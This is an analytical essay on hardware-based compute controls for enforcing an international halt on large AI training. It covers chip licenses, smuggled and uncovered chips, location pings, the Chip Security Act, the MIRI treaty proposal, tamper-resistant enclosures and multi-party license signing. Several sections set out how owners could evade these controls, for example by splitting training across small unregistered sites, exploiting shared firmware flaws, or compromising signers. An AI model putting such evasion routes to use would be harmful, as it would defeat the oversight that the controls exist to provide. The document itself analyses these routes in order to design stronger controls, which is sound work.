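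An authority need not let every chip keep running at full speed. It might give long licenses only to the chips that run essential services. If 2,000 of the 100,000 chips had three-day licenses, they could perform 5.2×10^23 FLOP, which would leave enough for the other 98,000 to have 82-minute licenses. The authority would then have to know which chips did which work, or accept limiting only their total computation, whatever work they did.

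The chips could also slow down before they stop. For example, each chip could run at full speed for two hours after its last license, then at 1 percent of its peak for three days, and then not at all. Across the fleet, the slow phase would add 2.6×10^23 FLOP, bringing the total to just under 10^24. The slow phase might barely affect a model that answers one user at a time, provided the control capped only the chip's arithmetic and did not keep halting the whole chip.

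Metering operations instead of clock cycles would also let lightly loaded chips keep running through long outages, without raising the maximum amount of computing that can continue after a license is withdrawn. With an operation meter, a license of 10^19 FLOP lasts 2 hours and 47 minutes on a chip running at its peak rate, 28 hours at 10 percent of peak, and 23 days at 0.5 percent. With a clock-cycle meter, the license would last for the same running time in all three cases. However, an operation meter is harder to build than a cycle counter.

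An authority could vary the length of licenses with the level of danger, issuing weekly licenses in quiet times and hourly ones once it became worried. But it cannot shorten licenses it has already issued, so the change would take up to a week to reach every chip. The policy works for dangers that build up over months, such as a rival's gradual withdrawal from a treaty. In an emergency that begins without warning, chips could keep computing until their weekly licenses expired.

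## Chips that the controls do not cover

Shortening licenses does not affect chips that need no license. These uncovered chips include those sold before the control existed, those from makers outside the scheme, and gaming cards that the rule leaves out. Clusters too small to be registered can also escape attention, and smugglers have moved many chips to places where the authority cannot inspect them. By the fleet bound, about 130 uncovered H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP during a 90-day halt, however quickly the covered chips stopped.

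### Chips sold before the control

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, but the count would be similar at 16 bits because most chips, like the H100, run about half as fast at that precision.

Suppose that every chip sold from then on had carried a control, and that the stock doubles every ten months.

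| Months after the control begins | Total stock (H100-equivalents) | Without the control | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 million | 22 million | 100% |
| 10 | 44 million | 22 million | 50% |
| 20 | 88 million | 22 million | 25% |
| 24 | 116 million | 22 million | 19% |

The old chips' share falls to 19 percent in two years only because the new chips outnumber them. If 5 percent of the old chips broke down each year, about 20 million would still be running. The fleet bound depends on their number and speed, not their share. At peak speed, 22 million H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in 45 seconds. Nobody could run them all as one cluster, because they belong to many owners in many countries, but an operator would need only a tiny fraction of them to perform that much computation.

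The ten-month doubling time is an assumption. The old chips' share after two years would be 9 percent if the stock doubled every seven months, and 25 percent if it doubled every year. The number of old chips would be the same in each case.

Growth matters much more before the control begins. If the stock doubles every ten months, it would reach about 47 million chips by December 2026, and every further ten months of delay would double the number of chips without the control. The longer chipmakers take to build adequate hardware security, the more uncovered chips there will be.

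A firmware update could bring some old chips under control, as Petrie proposed, but their owners would have to install it. Rahman notes that neither offline licensing nor location checks can be added to chips that lack certain firmware, and expects the gap to last as long as those chips remain useful. Even Nvidia's optional location software came first to its Blackwell chips, and the company was still exploring support for the older Hopper and Ampere generations, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Owners normally replace old chips when new ones do the same work with less electricity, but an old chip could be worth keeping just because it needs no license.

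### Smuggled chips

A license requirement would still work on a smuggled chip if the authority knew which chips to refuse licenses to, but the chips smuggled so far have no such control.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the AI computing power there. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips, because many of them are faster than an H100. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise stresses how uncertain such figures are.

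Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. First, it started with indictments and news reports, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. It reduced that total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in the Chinese market by the likely sales of each. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively. It is reassuring that they are close, although some of the same chips probably appear in the evidence for both.

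The weakest input to Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range from 10 to 80 percent. For a given number of detected chips, a detection rate of 10 percent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 percent.

For anyone trying to verify a halt in China, the gap between the low and high estimates matters more than their midpoint. The gap is 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is 10,000 times the 130 that could perform 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

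An Nvidia spokesperson quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) puts the diversion found in recent court cases at less than half of one percent and calls smuggling a "nonfactor". Court cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors have found. If the percentage refers to the world's stock of 22 million H100-equivalents, half a percent is 110,000, enough for a cluster larger than the 100,000-chip example. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of the company's chips had reached China through diversion, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

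Researchers have also found traces of restricted chips in use. Will Depue found that a finished model's weights can retain a pattern from their random starting values, and that this pattern depends on the type of chip that generated those values. Fakti's *AI's “DNA” reveals China's secrets* reports that Depue matched six models from four Chinese companies to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The method also correctly identified the chip type for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. But the pattern doesn't show where the chips were located, and Chinese companies have been able to rent chips in other countries legally.

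### What location checks can show

A location check based on signal delay, often called a ping, uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it, and the server times the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so

distance (km) ≤ 150 × round-trip delay (milliseconds)

If a chip in Malaysia replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometers away and cannot be in mainland China. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. If the reply took 20 milliseconds, the limit would be 3,000 kilometers, a range that includes southern China. The slower reply could mean that someone had moved the chip, or only that the local network was slow. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes this method as much less precise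 than GPS but harder to fake.

Tavenner reports that Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET compared five kinds of check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes pings. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with varying assumptions, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. CSET recommends using pings with a small number of physical inspections.

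CSET was assessing a tool for export enforcement, where the aim is to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. If 500 chips stop responding, an official has a useful lead, even if it takes months to follow up. But someone verifying a halt cannot account for those chips, which at peak speed could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days. A response shows where a chip is, or at least where its signing key is, but not what the chip is computing.

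Location checks would be more useful if the authority tied them to licenses. It could refuse to renew the license of any chip that was not shown to be in an approved area, and the chip would then stop without anyone having to find it. Chips without a license requirement would keep running, including those that smugglers have already moved.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the US bill that comes closest to requiring such checks. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted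 the chip. The bill would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could remove incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring. CSET found inventory software, among other methods, insufficiently secure, so the bill's effect will depend heavily on which mechanisms the department accepts.

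The chip industry has disputed whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives saying in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. In November, Nvidia decided to make some foreign cloud providers use its tracking software, which supports Foster's account.

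The bill would not create a way to stop chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, describes it as explicitly forbidding kill switches. But the sentence quoted there says only that the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Under that wording, a chipmaker could still add one voluntarily.

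The bill also would not cover most existing chips. In the committee's version, the duty applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would not apply to chips that stay in the United States, or to chips already installed abroad unless someone moved or resold them. If the stock of chips doubles every ten months, it would more than double during the year that the Commerce Department has to act.

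As of December 5, 2026, the bill was not law. Eastland reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed on December 3 to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

### Other makers and gaming cards

A government can require controls only from chipmakers under its jurisdiction. The United States could impose them on Nvidia but not on the Chinese company Huawei, which designs its own AI chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production, not counting smuggled chips. An American licensing scheme that began with new chips would have left all 1.2 million running.

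A mandatory stop might also increase the number of chips outside the scheme. A buyer that fears Washington could switch off its data center has a reason to choose a supplier outside Washington's control. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as back doors, according to TRT World. The Business Times calls Huawei's gain from a protected home market the strongest argument against tighter export limits. Export limits at least keep American chips from Chinese buyers, whereas a license requirement that drives those buyers to Huawei would leave them with chips that no American authority can stop. An agreement that included China could close this gap by requiring Huawei to build in the same control.

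The definition of a covered chip creates another gap. If a rule covers only chips above a certain speed, makers can sell chips just below that speed. Nvidia developed the H20 to comply with earlier US export limits, and Epoch AI estimates that China imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before the United States restricted the H20 too. Buyers can often make up for slower chips by buying more of them.

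Gaming cards pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Nvidia's RTX 4090 does 16-bit arithmetic at roughly a sixth of an H100's speed. The security firm Lava searched for GPUs accidentally left visible on the internet and found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs at addresses that appeared to be in China. Of these, 1,156 were RTX 4090s, according to The Vanguard USA. At peak speed they would equal about 190 H100s. The figure does not show how many such cards China has, because the sample includes only machines with a badly configured monitoring tool, and Lava warns that traffic from hardware elsewhere can pass through a Chinese address.

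These cards are poor substitutes for H100s in training a leading model, because each has much less memory and slower links to other cards. They are better suited to running smaller models that have already been trained. Exempting them would keep the rule from reaching millions of households, but it would also leave owners free to gather large numbers of cards in one place. Regulating the total speed of the chips at a site avoids having to decide which individual chips to cover.

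### The agreement proposed by MIRI researchers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) takes this approach. The four researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that AI far smarter than people would probably cause human extinction. Under their proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states in halting progress toward such AI, while people could keep using existing models.

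The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. According to Rahman, the agreement would also ban fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP. These limits are low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10^24, so the agreement would ban training either model.

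Owners could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together only in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, signs of heavy power use, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and would track new chips from the factory. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms that could distinguish training from inference, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections.

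The duty depends on how much computing power is in one place, so it applies to chips that the controls do not cover, including ten-year-old chips, Huawei chips and smuggled chips. But the coalition has to find the chips first, and the wide range in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate shows that a reliable count is still far off.

The limit of 16 H100s also leaves room for a substantial amount of computation. At about 9.9×10^14 FLOP/s per chip, the largest unregistered cluster could perform

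16 × 9.9×10^14 FLOP/s × 3.16×10^7 s ≈ 5×10^23 FLOP

in a year at 16-bit peak speed. That is half the limit above which training would be illegal. The cluster would pass 10^22 FLOP, the level at which a run needs approval, in about a week, or in 18 days at 40 percent of peak speed. In 8-bit arithmetic it could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. The developer would be breaking the agreement, but no inspector would be watching that cluster. A limit of two H100s would stretch the year to eight, at the cost of bringing many ordinary research workstations under inspection.

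### Countermeasures for small sites

Rahman, who also works at MIRI, finds that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed training limit by spreading the work across many small sites, each below the registration limit. A limit on cluster size therefore cannot enforce a training limit by itself. The coalition would also need to know how many chips each organization controls in total. Rahman recommends four measures and rates how well each would work against private groups and against states.

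| Measure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |
| Registration limit on memory | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |

A registry would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap a chip. Rahman considers it especially effective against training runs spread across several sites, because spreading a run out wastes computation and the developer therefore needs more chips than it would in a single data center. If many registered chips stopped reporting their location at once, that would alert the authorities. A registry works less well if it leaves out older chips, and many of those lack the features that location checks need.

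The memory limit would close a gap in the agreement's definition of a cluster. The 16-H100 limit counts only computing speed, but a site's memory determines how large a model its chips can hold. Rahman proposes that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s. Rahman calculates that a developer trying to evade the rules would then need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and that a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50 percent more. Machines with four to eight GPUs would remain exempt, as would rendering farms, whose graphics cards use a different kind of memory.

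Using more sites also increases the number of people who could report the operation, because each site needs people to buy, install and repair equipment. Rahman suggests rewarding those who report it, on the model of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports, and Rahman suggests extending them to illegal training. Such rewards require no changes to chips, so they could begin immediately. They would do little to reach people working on a secret government program abroad, which is why they are rated low against states.

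Financial investigators could look for organizations that split a large chip purchase into many small ones, much as banks look for customers who split deposits to avoid reporting rules. Rahman rejects limiting internet speeds, because limits strict enough to prevent this kind of training would severely burden ordinary users. Rahman also rejects monitoring internet traffic, which would probably fail because most of it is encrypted.

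Rahman concludes that these measures together would make hidden training detectable again, but concedes that no single one would defeat a determined state. The ratings are Rahman's own judgments, and Rahman does not estimate how likely the combination would be to catch a given operation or how long that would take.

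## Resistance to tampering

A covered chip stops only if its control works even when the owner doesn't want it to. In the fleet bound, a bypassed chip counts as uncovered, so 130 bypassed H100s, or 0.13 percent of a fleet of 100,000, could perform 10^24 FLOP during a 90-day halt.

### When the attacker owns the chip

Most work on chip security aims to protect a user's secrets from other people, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that a compute control has to restrain the user. An owner can take chips to a laboratory, ruin some while learning how to defeat the control, and keep trying for as long as that model of chip is worth running. The equipment for examining and altering chips is also getting cheaper.

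The security features on the H100 AI chip are meant to let cloud customers share machines safely and don't protect the chip's own operation from physical attack, according to Ansari, who cites the RAND report. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending AI laboratories against states, that makers of commercial AI chips don't plan for physical attacks. Protections on current server hardware rely on trusting whoever has physical access to it, according to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024). Researchers with that access have defeated such protections.

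CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to defeat a control, including a company avoiding a regulation, and describes three settings:

- **Minimally adversarial.** Attackers spend little and are very anxious not to be discovered.
- **Covertly adversarial.** Attackers will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid getting caught.
- **Openly adversarial.** Attackers will spend very large sums and don't care who finds out.

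An owner can move from one setting to another. A state that secretly cheats on a treaty is a covert adversary. If it renounces the treaty, it becomes an open adversary with the same chips and laboratories. Companies can be covert adversaries too. Petrie and Aarne give the example of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped make cars pass emissions tests they should have failed.

The designs differ in which settings they claim to withstand.

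| Design | Minimal | Covert | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware license | Suitable | Weak against skilled physical attack | No claim |
| Princeton throttling circuits | Assumes nobody alters the chip | No claim | No claim |
| Security blocks | Covered | Main target | Ambitious target |
| FlexHEG with tamper-evident enclosure | Covered | Sufficient with inspections | Insufficient |
| FlexHEG with tamper-responsive enclosure | Covered | Covered | Intended |

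Ansari thinks that signed firmware and secure boot can in principle deal with commercial firms trying to avoid fees or reporting. Petrie concedes that a firmware license could fail against a sophisticated physical attack, and designed the security blocks for that reason. The blocks are mainly meant to resist a secret private project with $1 billion to spend and, more ambitiously, a state that openly tries to unlock its chips. Ma, Forzani and colleagues consider an attacker with physical access to the chip but assume that nobody can change its circuits, so their results don't apply to tampering.

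Claims about flexHEG's security have become more modest. In July 2024, the *flex HEGs memo* said the check must have no technically workable way around it, even for highly sophisticated attackers. Two months later, the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* still proposed mechanisms that would withstand attacks by states. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought that states could probably defeat the best existing enclosures, and argued that a control is secure enough if defeating it isn't worthwhile for most actors. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, which they say made secret violations less worthwhile without perfect verification. The precedent is awkward because the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons program while it was a party to the convention.

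### Freeing one chip or the whole fleet

Some failures free only the chip that the attacker has worked on. If an owner has freed b chips before a halt begins, they can perform b·R·t FLOP during it, where R is the speed of one chip and t is the length of the halt. If the owner starts only when the halt begins, and frees m chips a day, the number grows steadily and the total is

R × m × t² / 2

with t in days and R in FLOP per day, which is about 8.6×10^19 for an H100. At ten chips a day, the freed chips would perform 3.5×10^24 FLOP in 90 days. To keep the total below 10^24, the authority would have to be confident that the owner could free fewer than three chips a day. An owner who had prepared in secret for a year would need to free only about one every three days to have 130 ready.

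Nobody has published a figure for m. Petrie and Aarne say that it would depend on the success rate, the equipment available, and the time and money each chip takes, and they find the cost per chip hard to estimate even for existing enclosures. Ansari argues that altering thousands of chips individually would be uneconomic even for a very capable state. That may well be true, but a project with $1 billion could spend $7.7 million on each of 130 chips.

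Petrie's goal for the security blocks has the same problem. The goal is to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, so a design could meet it and still let an owner use 9,999 H100s without authorization. Those chips could perform 7.8×10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The goal is reasonable for preventing large-scale chip theft but much too loose for this halt.

For now, buying chips that have no license requirement is cheaper for an attacker than tampering with chips that have one. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 130 H100s without the requirement cost about $4 million. Even at several times that price on the black market, buying them would be easier than running a laboratory for tampering. Strong protection against tampering will therefore do little to make a halt more effective until chips without the requirement become scarce.

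Other failures free many chips from their controls at once. The table shows how quickly the chips freed by one successful attack could perform 10^24 FLOP, if each runs at the speed of an H100.

| Failure | Chips freed | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One altered chip | 1 | 32 years |
| One defeated enclosure around a rack | 72 | 161 days |
| A flaw in the firmware of a tenth of the fleet | 10,000 | 28 hours |
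| A flaw in the firmware of the whole fleet | 100,000 | 2 h 47 min |

A firmware flaw that bypasses the controls on one chip bypasses them on all, because every chip runs the same code. Theft of the key that signs licenses would have the same effect. In a worst-case bound, the number of bypassed chips then jumps from nearly zero to N, the size of the fleet, and the length of the licenses no longer matters.

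The average number of bypassed chips doesn't show whether chips fail independently or together. Suppose that an owner has an independent 0.1 percent chance of bypassing each of 100,000 chips. The owner would bypass 100 chips on average and almost never more than 150. Now suppose that the owner has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a firmware flaw that bypasses all 100,000 chips at once, and no other way to bypass any of them. The average is still 100, but the owner bypasses either every chip or none. In the first case, an authority could set an upper bound of 150 bypassed chips. In the second, no bound below 100,000 holds with more than 99.9 percent confidence.

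A guarantee with a stated confidence can also hide the difference. The claim that, with 95 percent probability, at most ten chips will break the rule would be false for the first fleet and true for the second, even though the second fleet's rare failure would be a thousand times worse.

A figure like 0.1 percent would also be hard to estimate. A maker can measure how often individual controls fail by testing many chips. But if a million chips run the same firmware, testing them all reveals little more about firmware flaws than testing one, because a test that misses a flaw in one chip will probably miss it in the rest. Years without a known bypass would also be weak evidence, since an owner who found a flaw would have good reason to keep it secret until a halt was ordered.

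CNAS's security module would block chips that lacked corrected firmware, forcing owners to install it. This helps if defenders find a firmware flaw before the owner does. An owner who has already used the flaw to bypass the chip's licensing may be able to bypass the update requirement too. A flaw in the silicon is worse because, as ACM Queue notes, no update can repair compromised hardware.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the designs, so that an attacker who defeats one can free only some of the chips. They also expect new generations about every two years to correct earlier flaws, which would force attackers to start again. Both measures would help, but neither comes close to meeting the example's limit. To keep one flaw from freeing more than 130 of 100,000 chips, the fleet would need about 770 designs with unrelated flaws. New generations also don't fix the flaws in older chips,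 which people may keep running.

### The argument for thousands of blocks

Petrie argues that security blocks reverse the attacker's advantage in computer security, where one successful attack is usually enough to defeat the defender. If thousands of independent blocks can each stop the chip, the attacker has to defeat every one of them without damaging the ordinary circuits nearby.

Let p be the chance of defeating one block without damage, and n the number of blocks that the attacker must defeat. If the blocks fail independently,

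chance of freeing the chip = p^n

An attacker who defeats 99.9 percent of blocks would almost always free a chip with one block from its controls. The chance falls to 37 percent with 1,000 blocks and to about one in 22,000 with 10,000. At 10,000 blocks, the attacker would ruin nearly three million chips to get 130 working ones.

The result depends heavily on n. Petrie writes in one place that the attacker must defeat every block and in another that the attacker must disable the majority. If half were enough, the same attacker would succeed almost every time. Petrie expects the stricter requirement to apply, reasoning that one faulty part spoils the whole computation. But chipmakers routinely sell chips with some faulty cores switched off, so for the stricter requirement to hold, the blocks have to control functions that the chip cannot do without.

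Independence is the weakest premise. Identical blocks share a circuit design, a signature algorithm and a public key, so a mistake in any of these affects all of them. If c is the chance that the attacker finds a shared flaw, then

chance of freeing the chip = c + (1 − c) × p^n

Redundant blocks make chip-by-chip tampering much harder, but they don't protect against a flaw they all share. With c at 1 percent, the chance of freeing a chip is at least 1 percent, however many blocks it has. Every chip of that model contains the same blocks, so the flaw would free the whole fleet.

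Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip, with different layouts and algorithms, including some that use no cryptography. If three kinds each had a 1 percent chance of a discoverable flaw shared by all blocks of that kind, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. For this to work, each kind would have to be able to stop the chip by itself. The flaws would also probably be somewhat related if the same engineers designed all three kinds with the same software.

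Ansari doubts that a block of 40,000 transistors has enough room for the defenses that smart cards and payment terminals have needed. This objection seems easier to answer, because even if the defenses made each block five times as large, 10,000 blocks would take up only 2.5 percent of the transistors on an H100.

The second premise is that every useful path through the chip passes through a block. The formula depends on the number of blocks on the least protected path, not the total on the chip. If a useful path had only three blocks, the attacker in the example would succeed 99.7 percent of the time. If a single oversight in the layout left a useful path with no blocks, a program that used only that path would run without a license on every chip of that model.

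The third premise is that the factory makes the chip as designed. *BARE-AI* (2026), which proposes monitors inside AI chips to protect models from corruption, acknowledges that a hidden change made during design or manufacture could bypass any monitor on the chip, including its own. ACM Queue reports that one semiconductor company can have more than 16,000 suppliers. Ansari considers tampering at the factory the more serious threat from states, because a change made there spreads through an entire production run. O'Gara and colleagues add that growing chip complexity makes it harder for attackers to locate a security feature and for defenders to locate a hidden change.

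This premise is safer with some chipmakers than with others. When the United States restricts exports of Nvidia chips, it has jurisdiction over the designer. If a treaty required Huawei to build the same control into its chips, the company would answer to one of the states the control was meant to restrain. Petrie and Aarne expect that such states may take part in design and manufacturing, and think that subtle weaknesses introduced there could be very hard to rule out. Auditors could compare finished chips with the published design, but each side would have to trust the comparison.

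### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof enclosures

An enclosure is a sealed casing meant to keep an attacker away from the control. An attacker can get into a tamper-evident enclosure, but doing so leaves marks that an inspector can notice quickly and cheaply. O'Gara and colleagues call protection tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and the budget to defeat it. An enclosure that is tamper-proof against a smuggler may therefore not be tamper-proof against a state.

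Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for checking what chips have done in the past. It may not need a battery, and data centers could use the kinds of seals and continuous video used in nuclear inspection. Some older seals are imperfect, but Petrie and Aarne think an owner could hardly tamper with a large fraction of a data center's chips unnoticed. The 130 chips in the example are only 0.13 percent of the 100,000, so even if the seals never failed, inspectors would have to examine about 2,300 chips at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. They would also have to assume that every chip the owner reported lost had been bypassed.

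A halt has to last, but an owner who no longer fears discovery can break the seals and keep computing. Petrie and Aarne therefore say that guarantees about future use need a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the chip before anyone can reach the control. Sensors detect changes in, for example, a mesh of fine conductors in the enclosure wall. If the mesh breaks, the enclosure might erase the chip's keys or blow fuses inside the chip, so that it can no longer add to the residual compute.

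The sensors need power even when the machine is unplugged. To avoid relying on a battery, the chip could derive a secret key from the physical properties of the wall, so that damage to the wall would destroy the key. But deriving the key may take seconds, while active sensors can react in roughly milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that some threats would require both the key and the sensors. The chip must also be unable to run without whatever the key protects. If every chip's key protects the same thing, one leaked copy could undo the protection across the fleet.

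Enclosures of this kind already protect small security processors. The US standard, FIPS 140, has four levels, and in April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale at the highest level. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cautions that the standard was not explicitly written with state attackers in mind, and lists a tamper-resistant module for AI chips among projects that still need doing. Thiergart and colleagues describe the kind of opponent such a module would face as about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They are concerned with the theft of AI models, where one compromised device can be enough, so an enclosure that only has to protect a halt could be somewhat weaker.

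AI chips are harder to enclose than security processors because they give off more heat. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, which air or liquid has to carry through the enclosure's wall without leaving an opening for an attacker. An enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to cool and quicker to introduce. But technicians could not open it to replace a broken chip, and an attacker who defeated two of them would have 144 chips.

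False alarms would also be a problem, because each one would destroy a working chip. If each of 100,000 enclosures gave one false alarm in a hundred years, the fleet would lose 1,000 chips a year, at a cost of about $31 million at 2025 prices. The alarms would add only about 6 percent to the fleet's unexpected interruptions, which would already number about 17,000 a year from all causes at the rate Meta reported for training on its H100s. A milder response could lock the chip until its maker had examined it, but the maker would then need a way to unlock chips, which an attacker might learn to use.

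## Who can order a stop, and the risk of wrongful shutdown

An owner can keep computing through a halt without tampering with any chips if someone signs new licenses for them. The bound on residual compute assumes that signing stops when it should. A signer who takes a bribe, gives in to a threat or disagrees with the halt can keep the whole fleet running. A signer can also shut down chips that should be running by refusing to renew their licenses, because the chips stop whether or not the refusal is justified.

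### The maker, a regulator or several states

The chip's maker could start signing soonest, because it already signs the firmware. But it earns its money from customers who want their chips to run, and outsiders may put pressure on it. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned on November 12 and returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the board, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the company an example of why technology billionaires cannot reliably police themselves, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The affair raised concerns about chip sales rather than signing keys, but a company able to stop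 most of the world's AI chips would be a much bigger target for foreign spies and its own government.

A national regulator doesn't depend on chip sales and has to answer to courts. The US Commerce Department has already ordered a stop without any control in the chips. It "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Licenses would let a regulator target a stop more narrowly, but Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a government issuing a separate license for each device could single out particular users. They think region locking, in which a chip runs only if it is close enough to an approved server, is less open to abuse because it treats every chip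 in an area alike.

A chip's maker can sometimes keep control even when a regulator signs the licenses. In Petrie's firmware design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the maker could sign new firmware with a different key or no license check. The security blocks avoid this because their key is wired into the circuit.

Several states could also sign jointly. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a scheme in which a large training run can begin only if several parties sign, which is "akin to distributing a veto". Ansari rates the idea as speculative, the lowest level on the survey's scale. It has no prototype, and nobody has settled who would sign, how they would manage the keys, or what would happen if one stopped responding.

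### Three signatures out of five

Suppose that five states each hold a key, and that a chip accepts a license only if any three of them have signed it. Two states cannot keep the chips running by themselves. They cannot stop the chips either, because the other three can still sign. If a license needs k signatures out of n, then

signers needed to keep the chips running = k

signers needed to stop them = n − k + 1

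The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so if one more signature is required to protect against wrongful approval, deadlock takes one fewer refusal. The table shows the effect for five states, assuming that each independently has a 1 percent chance of signing a license it should refuse and a 1 percent chance of failing to sign one it should approve.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop every chip | Chance of wrongful approval | Chance of deadlock |
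|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.1% | 1 in 20 million |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 in 20 million | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |

These chances apply to one renewal. If licenses last 2 hours and 47 minutes, the states have to renew them about 3,150 times a year. If all five states had to approve each renewal, they would fail to renew about 155 times a year. If three of the five were enough, there would be a 3 percent chance of at least one failure in a year.

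It is reasonable to assume that equipment failures are independent, but not that states' political decisions are. If three of the five states are allies, they can run or stop everyone's chips whenever they agree to. Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar vote on the rules that chips enforce, and worry that a majority could slow down a type of chip used mainly by one state. They therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. They put the votes needed for a veto at n − k, or two in this example, but two refusals still leave the three signatures required, so a veto takes n − k + 1, or three.

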